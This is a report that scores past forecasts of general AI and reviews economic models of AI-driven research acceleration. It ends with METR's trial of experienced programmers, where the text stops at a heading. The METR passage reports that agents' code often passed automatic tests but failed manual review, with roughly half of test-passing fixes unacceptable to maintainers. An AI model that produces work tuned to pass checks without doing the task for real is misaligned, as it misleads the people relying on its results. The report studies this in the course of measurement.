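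Good was more careful than the others. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century. Forecasts with slightly better than even odds often fail, so one failure is weak evidence that the odds were wrong.

The website counts Good's prediction as false anyway. It also assigns a deadline of 2021 to Andrew Ng's remark that AI could automate mental tasks that take one second "either now or in the near future". More importantly, it lists only incorrect predictions, so readers can't use it to work out how often predictions about AI are wrong.

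Some sceptics did badly too. In a 1965 report for RAND, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism and noted that a ten-year-old novice had beaten a chess program. Two years later Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT. He said he had only described the programs of the time and had never claimed that a computer couldn't beat him. He was right that Simon's ten-year forecast was far too short, but anyone who took the weakness of those programs as a lasting limit was soon proved wrong.

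### Always twenty years away

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied a larger collection of predictions so that they wouldn't have to rely on famous failures. It contained 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some made as early as 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest an audience but far enough away that they may have retired before anyone checks.

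Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", but the comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that the published data didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column describing how each person arrived at a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. They agreed that this was an error, but Sarma and colleagues were still citing the conclusion in 2026.

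The clustering doesn't depend on that column, but it may partly reflect which forecasts get published. The collection is mostly public statements, and someone who expects general AI in 20 years is more likely to write an article about it than someone who expects it in 200.

Later surveys partly test whether researchers simply name a date about 20 years away. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away in 2016 and about 18 years away in December 2024. The latest figure falls within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But if researchers had simply kept naming a date the same number of years away, the date would have moved eight years later between those surveys. Instead, it moved 19 years earlier.

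### When forecasts became too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the first 38 questions from a tournament the institute held in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave it 24.6%.

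The participants overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

AI researchers made a larger error about mathematics. Their median forecast in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey.

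*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) did better in 2025, when its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. This has now happened, though 2040 was a generous deadline and substantial help alone would have counted. Todd, who had argued since early 2025 that general AI might well arrive by 2030, gave only a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Todd thought there might be a large gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

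Todd also joined LEAP in August 2025 and has since compared its forecasts, including Todd's own, with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
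| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical panellist underestimated the results by even more. Todd expected the time horizon to reach 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October that still looked about right.

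Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the faster trend continued. Todd had also underestimated how quickly a low score can grow. If a model's score on a hard test rises from 2% to 4% in six months, adding two points every six months gives a forecast of 12% two years later, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. Doubling has to stop before 100%, but by then the model gets most of the questions right.

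### A crowd that came closer

Epoch AI scored forecasts for 2025 from a separate group of 421 people, who had answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model, just before or while people were answering, so the table includes o3's scores where they were higher.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
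| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing bugs in real software | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, security competition problems | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
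| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts for the benchmarks were good, and the one for FrontierMath, a score of 40% by the end of 2025, was almost exact. Well into that year, Todd expected only 32% by the end of 2026. Most of the 421 forecasters had followed AI closely, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They also had to look only one year ahead, and those who had seen o3's result already knew that the FrontierMath score had jumped from 2% to 24%.

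Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue. The starting figure was out of date, since the companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. But the forecasters also mostly assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

### Forecasts that held or ran fast

Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on national output and employment by now, and Todd reports that they were right. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also overestimated public concern about AI, which fits this pattern. So forecasters underestimated progress in test scores, mathematics and revenue, but not AI's effect on the wider economy. Forecasts of when every occupation will be automated depend much more on these wider economic effects, where expectations of slow change have held up.

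Company leaders made the boldest public predictions. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that covers AI, Demis Hassabis thought in early 2025 that general AI was three to five years away, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected a "country of geniuses" in a data centre within two or three years. Neither deadline has passed. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours suggests a rule of thumb that what the leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

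Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of code at some point between June and September 2025, but progress was slower than he expected. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written that autumn, judged that this hadn't happened. Redwood also thought the share of code was a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff said AI made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably already writing most of their code. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Anthropic reported by mid-2026 that Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

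In March 2025, Anthropic also officially said it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. The company uses the term for AI that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood put the chance of this forecast coming true at about 6%, and said it would consider the forecast false if AI clearly couldn't run AI research by itself, or do most remote office work, by July 2027.

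To make Anthropic's prediction easier to check early, Redwood worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On that schedule, by September 2026 AI would have to succeed at most of an AI company's engineering tasks that take people many months. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents still couldn't complete most of its four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help. The measures aren't identical, but the gap is very large, so Anthropic's date now depends on very fast progress in the next few months.

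However, Redwood's own near-term forecast underestimated the pace of progress. Redwood expected METR's trend to reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, but METR measured up to 27 hours in November, on harder tasks.

### Scoring AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI automates programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, meaning that he thought earlier and later dates equally likely. His median had moved later by the time they published, though many readers took 2027 to be the authors' median. All the authors still thought 2027 was among the most likely single years. Both can be true because a forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later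 than its peak.

The authors score the story by comparing how far each quantity, such as revenue or a benchmark score, has actually moved with how far it moved in the story over the same time. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, put overall progress at about 65% of the story's pace. The story's final acceleration runs from January to December 2027, roughly 21 to 32 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, so at that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

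In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. The result depends on how the authors combine the measures. In the earlier grading, seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Averaging all 15 gave 75%, but the authors preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't count for nearly half.

A single overall percentage also hides large differences in accuracy between predictions. The story's leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd reports that Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But AI had sped up research less than the story predicted, and its authors now think this is partly because they overestimated the speed-up at the start. The story correctly made automated coding the main development of early 2026. It also predicted that China would combine its AI projects into one national effort by the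 middle of that year, which hadn't happened. It put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead at the end of 2025 was two months at most.

The authors graded their own work, though they published the predictions and results for others to check. A score of 70% to 90% is very good for such a specific story. But the score covers only the part before the intelligence explosion, and the most disputed part comes after that.

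### Why expected dates swung

Forecast dates for general AI moved earlier at the start of 2025, moved later during that year, and moved earlier again in 2026. Reasoning models caused the first change, because they could suddenly do many things that earlier models failed at. In early 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that general AI would arrive in July 2031. About a year later, its forecast was November 2033.

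80,000 Hours gives several reasons for that delay. Developers had trained reasoning models on checkable problems and hoped the skill would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organising an event, but it mostly didn't. More than two-thirds of the improvement also seemed to come from letting models think for longer. That costs money every time someone asks a question, and developers couldn't keep multiplying thinking time without far more chips. *AI 2027* added a year or two to its dates because its first model had left out how improvements to AI get harder to find.

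Then Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy had called AI agents "slop" and expected them to need another decade. Two months later he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Rob Wiblin recorded 80,000 Hours' explanation of the longer timelines in January 2026, then added a note in February saying the mood had completely reversed. By April, Lifland had moved his median date for an automated coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, a change the AI Futures Project attributes mostly to faster progress in programming.

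Wiblin also had to withdraw part of the earlier explanation. Redwood Research found that AI's cost on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of a person's, even as the tasks became longer. The models' reasoning had grown longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks. By July, Wiblin expected general AI about a year sooner than he had in January.

Wiblin's main evidence for a later date was AI's poor record at running businesses. The company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and found an electricity supplier, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin still counted it as a partial success that the café was serving coffee at all, since many new cafés run by people also fail.

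The measured rate of progress changed much less than people's optimism did. Epoch AI combines about 40 benchmarks into one index, and Wiblin reports that this index began to rise two to three times as fast in September 2024 and was still rising at that rate in mid-2026. If so, forecasters who pushed their dates back in 2025 were reacting to disappointment with particular models while the overall trend continued. They had reasonable arguments, and the index measures performance on tests, not usefulness. But agents seem to have become useful fairly suddenly, once they made few enough mistakes to finish a long job, and steadily improving reliability could produce such a sudden change.

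Even careful people kept being surprised by how fast AI progressed. In the same July episode, Wiblin said the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived, "at least not yet". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof two months later. In August, Lifland thought his earlier median forecast of 2030 for a superhuman coder looked about right. By November, he and his co-authors expected a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027.

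### From test scores to dates

Someone who predicts test scores well may still be poor at predicting when general AI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute compared 2022 tournament participants' scores on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. So a government couldn't have used the short-term results to choose whose long-term warnings to believe. However, 38 questions is a small sample, and the comparison concerned risks rather than arrival dates.

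Individual forecasters in the tournament, including the superforecasters, also failed to beat a simple formula that extended each current trend. This is a reason not to trust expert judgement over a measured trend when forecasting the next year or two. The finding is much less useful for forecasting general AI, because people don't agree on which trend to extend or how far it has to go.

In Epoch AI's data, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. The two groups can agree about next year's scores and still disagree about when general AI will arrive. Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, differ mainly over how much a high score reveals about a system's ability to do real work. Watching whether AI can do whole jobs might settle that disagreement, but scoring more benchmark forecasts won't.

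Nobody can score a forecast of when general AI will arrive by comparing it with the true date, because there isn't one yet. A deadline that passes gives only a partial score. Redwood supposed that Anthropic meant about a 50% chance of powerful AI by its date, compared with Redwood's 6%. The two possible outcomes would count as follows:

- If powerful AI doesn't arrive in time, Redwood gave that outcome 94% and Anthropic gave it 50%. Someone who trusted both equally should then put about 65% on Redwood being the better guide (94 ÷ 144).
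- If it does arrive, Anthropic gave that outcome 50% and Redwood gave it 6%. The same person should put about 89% on Anthropic (50 ÷ 56).

A missed deadline would therefore be fairly weak evidence against Anthropic's forecast, while AI arriving by then would be strong evidence against Redwood's. The same applies to older failed forecasts. Simon stated his prediction for 1985 as a certainty, so he deserves a bad score, but a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance would have been penalized very little.

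Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasts of an early arrival attract money and talent, which may bring general AI sooner, but they may also prompt regulation that delays it. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody slows development down, so if governments do, it may never be possible to score those dates fairly.

The next questions from the 2022 tournament close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that general AI exists, which avoids having to define the term. Superforecasters gave his doing so a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

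## Models of how general AI could speed up discovery

Forecasters who expect general AI within a year or two usually expect AI to speed up its own development. I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, and economists have since expressed it in equations. They have also modelled other sciences and the wider economy, where predictions range from growth ten times as fast as today's to gradual change over decades.

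### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better than people at designing machines.
3. It could use that skill to design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine could do the same, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

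Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it would "unquestionably" follow, but that last step needs evidence. A better machine is a better designer, but further improvements are harder to find because its predecessors have already made the easiest ones. Suppose each machine designs 10% faster than the one before. If each new design takes 5% more work than the last, the intervals between new machines get shorter. If each takes 20% more work, the intervals get longer and progress slows down, even with machines doing all the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Altho­ff and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to Good, that progress need not accelerate just because AI can do all of AI research.

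The feedback could also occur with a machine less capable than Good's. A system that only matched expert researchers could still speed up research, because a company could run so many copies. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone could run enough copies to do the daily work of 20 million researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. This comes from dividing the roughly 10^13 tokens OpenAI can generate each day by the 500,000 or so that AI models used on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues allow that the estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and they assume that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

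They also expect AI companies to automate their own research before most other work, because this research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success. The feedback could therefore start before general AI exists and help produce it.

### A growth model for AI software

Most of the recent models concern software, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, while new chips require factories that take years to build. The standard equation comes from the economics of innovation:

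rate of improvement in S = c × E^a × S^(1−b)

- S is the quality of the software, for example how much work an AI system does with a given amount of compute.
- E is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- a is the return to research effort. Doubling E multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^a.
- b measures how fast ideas get harder to find as the software gets better.
- c is a constant.

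Dividing by S gives the growth rate, c × E^a × S^(−b). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as S rises. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. E is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(a−b).

Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so the next doubling takes 7% less time. After ten doublings, the next one takes half as long as the first did. If a is 0.4 and b is still 0.5, each doubling takes 7% more time than the last, and after ten doublings the next one takes twice as long as the first. Researchers usually report the ratio a ÷ b, called *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, and *r* is 1.2 in the first example and 0.8 in the second.

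In the accelerating case, S becomes infinite after about 15 times the duration of its first doubling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this would happen. Some limit would stop the growth first, but the equation might still describe much of the rise.

### Estimates of the feedback

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, warn that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but Chan and colleagues report the 90% intervals as 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so progress in those areas might well slow down. Ho and Whitfill had to measure research effort by counting people who had published papers in each area, which leaves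 out people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped.

Chan and colleagues averaged the estimates for the three areas and got a = 1.40 and b = 1.01. With those values, each doubling takes 24% less time than the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

That calculation probably gives too short a time, even if *r* is right. Most economists assume that *a* is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. If *a* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17. Both times are very short, so the difference matters much less than whether *r* is above 1.

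In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that such an acceleration had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These estimates are partly guesses, because nobody has observed fully automated research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind calls the evidence on returns inconclusive but thinks explosive growth in software remains plausible.

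The past may also be a poor guide to *r*. Companies improved their algorithms while their stock of chips was growing very fast, and some of those improvements work well only in very large models, so *r* may be lower when the stock of chips is fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining and treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to several worse ones. These estimates may be too low if a very good researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones can.

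Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of this by asking how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of AI research. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of capabilities made research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain since the launch of coding agents at roughly 9% per point, though it seems to be rising. In a 2026 note for METR, two of them call the calculation a very loose first draft. They list several reasons why an acceleration might not last, but say they cannot rule out a long and rapid one.

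### Experiments need compute

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. If millions of AI systems did this research on the same chips, they could spend much of their time waiting for results.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far extra thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. They looked at how companies changed the amount of compute per employee as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If companies shift strongly towards the cheaper input, each can probably replace the other fairly well. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily this happens. If it is above 1, more thinking can keep research growing on a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips eventually limits research.

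Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity in two ways, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and got opposite results. When they counted raw compute, it was 2.58. When they counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. More efficient algorithms don't remove this limit, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiments and the largest models by the same proportion.

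The data can't show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could if the true ratio changed over the years, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

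The usual reply is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. They already use small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and AI might get better at choosing which experiments to run. But Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that most improve large models take the most compute to find and test. Small experiments may therefore miss these algorithms.

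Another reply is that a limit set by chips could still be very high. Davidson discusses a common formula for combining compute and thinking in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* If the two have equal weight, it is:

research output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × thinking^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the term for thinking shrinks towards zero as thinking becomes unlimited. If compute and thinking both start at 1, compute stays there and ρ is −0.2, output can rise to at most (½)^(−5), or 32. That would fit a year of research into less than two weeks. But if ρ is −1, output can only double. The strength of a chip shortage as an argument against an intelligence explosion therefore depends on how severe the shortage would be, and there is no good measurement of ρ.

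### Steps that AI can't do

The steps that still need people can also limit how much AI speeds up a research project. Suppose a project takes ten days, and AI does five days' worth of the work ten times as fast. The project now takes 5.5 days, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would still take five days.

The limit rises as AI learns to do more of the steps. It is tenfold if AI can do 90% of the work and a hundredfold at 99%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also allows researchers to do more of one kind of work to make up partly for having less of another. For example, they might run more experiments instead of thinking harder about each one. With the elasticity that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the limits are much higher:

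| Share of research tasks AI can do | Limit with a fixed mix of tasks | Limit with an elasticity of 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

Both columns assume that AI labour is unlimited and that people move to the tasks AI can't do, so they show the most research possible compared with people working alone. Reaching such a limit requires an enormous amount of AI labour, which is why Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research it does with a given amount of compute. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks hold research back, while if only capability improves, the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

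Tadepalli estimates the returns to research separately for capability and efficiency. Like *r*, each has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, progress kept accelerating 49% of the time. In this model, an explosion can begin before AI can do every research task, contrary to a common assumption, because the share left to people can keep shrinking without reaching zero.

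But 49% is too high as an overall probability. Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, and leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments. It also assumes that each improvement in AI keeps reducing the share of tasks left to humans at a steady rate. Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. If one essential task can't be automated, such as choosing which research direction is worth a year's work, the limit will stop rising.

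### Trials take time

Some work has to happen in order. A baker with a hundred ovens can test a hundred recipes tonight, but a recipe based on tonight's results has to wait until tomorrow. AI companies face a similar delay when their next step depends on the results of a large training run, which can take three months or more.

Ray Solomonoff suggested in 1985 that each time AI researchers doubled computing speed, the next doubling might take them half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, then six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord shows that this requires the doublings to become almost instantaneous. If every doubling takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number can fit into four years, so the speed would stay finite.

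Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose every round takes three months, and four successive rounds bring 2-fold, 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold improvements. The total improvement after one year is more than 32,000-fold. Waiting time therefore rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not an explosion in the ordinary sense. Developers might also shorten the wait by training models more efficiently, or by improving an existing model instead of starting again.

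Coordination also limits how much research can speed up. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test more ideas at once, but someone would have to develop it first.

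Trammell argues that the outcome depends on how fast such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of AI researchers, the standard model still holds. If they improve more slowly, the technological explosion is slower, and if they improve too slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without continuing to raise it. He thinks automated research will probably still produce an explosion, but the standard models can't predict when, because in them any number of researchers can work usefully at once. Copies of an AI system are easy to brief, since they can share code and results directly, but they tend to share biases.

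Physical trials slow discovery more in other fields than in AI research. Chemists have to wait for reactions, and doctors have to wait for patients to recover or get worse. AI could choose better trials and run some of them as simulations. But a simulation is only as accurate as the knowledge it is built on, and in biology much of that knowledge still has to come from experiments.

### Growth in other sciences and the economy

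In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They found similar declines in research productivity in farming and medicine. For the United States as a whole, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

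The number of human researchers can't keep doubling every 13 years forever. AI could supply the extra effort, and AI labour would double in much less than 13 years even if it grew at a modest pace. This is the best argument that general AI would speed up discovery in most fields, whether or not it caused an explosion in any of them.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the problem of unautomated steps to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). As machines make some things very cheap, people spend a growing share of their money on what machines still can't provide. Farming, for example, became far more productive in the twentieth century, but its share of the economy became so small that further gains added little to total growth. If machines gradually take over tasks but some essential ones always remain, growth can stay steady, as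 it did through two centuries of automation. If machines can take over every task, including research, growth can become explosive.

Economic growth could also speed up without better research. In a review of models of full automation, Trammell and Korinek conclude that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines. A bakery can now use its profits to buy more ovens, but it can't produce more people to run them. If robots could do the baking and build more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as people reinvested. Automating research as well would speed up growth further, but automating research alone might not be enough to cause such a dramatic rise.

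In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the case that AI automation could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. If growth rose from 3% a year to 30%, the world economy would double in less than three years instead of about 23. They considered nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. They called such growth plausible but said that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

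Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine research and production in one model. Better software helps researchers in other fields, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. This result relies on extending recent trends in AI far beyond anything economists have observed, so it is more useful for showing that several weak feedbacks can add up to a strong one than as a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that feedback outside software might take five to 20 years instead of a few months.

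### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect none of this to happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last step usually takes decades. Factory owners needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing the steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until they had redesigned the building and reorganised the work. Hospitals and courts have a further reason to change slowly, because their mistakes can do serious harm.

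Their argument is convincing for most of the economy, where AI's effects on output and employment have so far been small. It is less convincing for AI research, because an AI company can change its own working methods in weeks and let an agent write code without outside approval. But slow adoption elsewhere could still hold AI research back, because customers' spending helps pay for new chips.

Cunningham and colleagues consider another way AI research could accelerate for some time with little effect on the economy. AI systems might become very good at improving algorithms, where they can easily check their work, without improving much at other jobs.

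| View | Main assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Each machine can always design a better one | Machines soon far surpass people |
| Standard software model | AI can do all AI research, and *r* stays above 1 | AI progress becomes many times faster, possibly within two years |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | Some essential tasks may resist automation | Steady growth if they do, possibly explosive growth if not |
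| Erdil and Besiroglu | AI can replace human labour almost everywhere | Growth of about 30% a year is plausible |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Organisations change slowly, whatever AI can do | Large effects, spread over decades |

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Erdil and Besiroglu mainly about what happens after AI becomes capable of most work. Good and the software modellers address how quickly AI reaches that point.

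### Why the dates spread out

Feedback makes forecasts very sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose AI takes over all AI research today, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, and general AI needs either five or 20 more doublings.

| a − b | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 24% shorter | 14 months | 1.6 years |
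| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 20 months | 4.2 years |
| 0 | The same | 23 months | 7.5 years |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 26 months | 15.7 years |

The feedback changes the date by about a year if general AI is five doublings away, but by 14 years if it is 20 doublings away, even with the same starting doubling time. Forecasters also don't know how many doublings remain or when AI will be able to take over the research, and each uncertainty multiplies the effect of the others. In the AI Futures Model, too, a small change in one setting can move the dates by decades.

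The feedback also widens the gap between when AI meets one definition of general AI and when it meets another. If AI improves faster mainly at tasks that computers can check, it might soon meet a definition based on desk work but still be far from one that covers every occupation.

In the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence, according to DeepMind's paper. That is well below what the central estimates of *r* suggest, so most respondents either doubted that returns would stay high or expected one of the other limits to matter.

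Tadepalli's simulations indicate that measuring the rate of efficiency progress would help most in predicting whether progress will keep accelerating. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of simulations when that rate was in the fastest fifth of the simulated range, and in none when it was in the slowest fifth. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten, and AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow the range.

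## Measured effects of AI on research

How much AI could speed up research depends partly on how much it already does. METR has studied this through experiments that randomly assign when people may use AI, and through records from inside Anthropic, whose researchers use it heavily. Experiments can show that AI caused a change, but usually only in small pieces of work. A company's records cover a whole research programme, but other things changed there besides AI.

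### A trial with experienced programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 programmers who had long worked on large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as fixing bugs and adding features. METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, then compared the working times. Domenic, one of the programmers, listed 19 tasks in advance, each estimated at two hours or less. One was a small change to make code that reads web addresses match a revised standard, and he was not allowed to use AI for it.

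METR chose at random which jobs programmers could use AI for, because programmers normally use it for jobs it does well. If they had chosen themselves, the jobs done with AI might have taken less time only because they were easier.

The programmers took 19% longer to complete the tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this result partly to inexperience with AI tools.

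METR also ran an AI agent by itself on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed a manual review. This problem had shrunk but not disappeared by March 2026. In a study listed in METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the bug fixes that recent agents wrote and that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. Counting passed tests therefore overestimates how much finished work an agent has done.

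The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the programmers used models from early 2025. They also knew their projects unusually well, so AI helped them less than it would help a newcomer.

### Why METR had to change the trial

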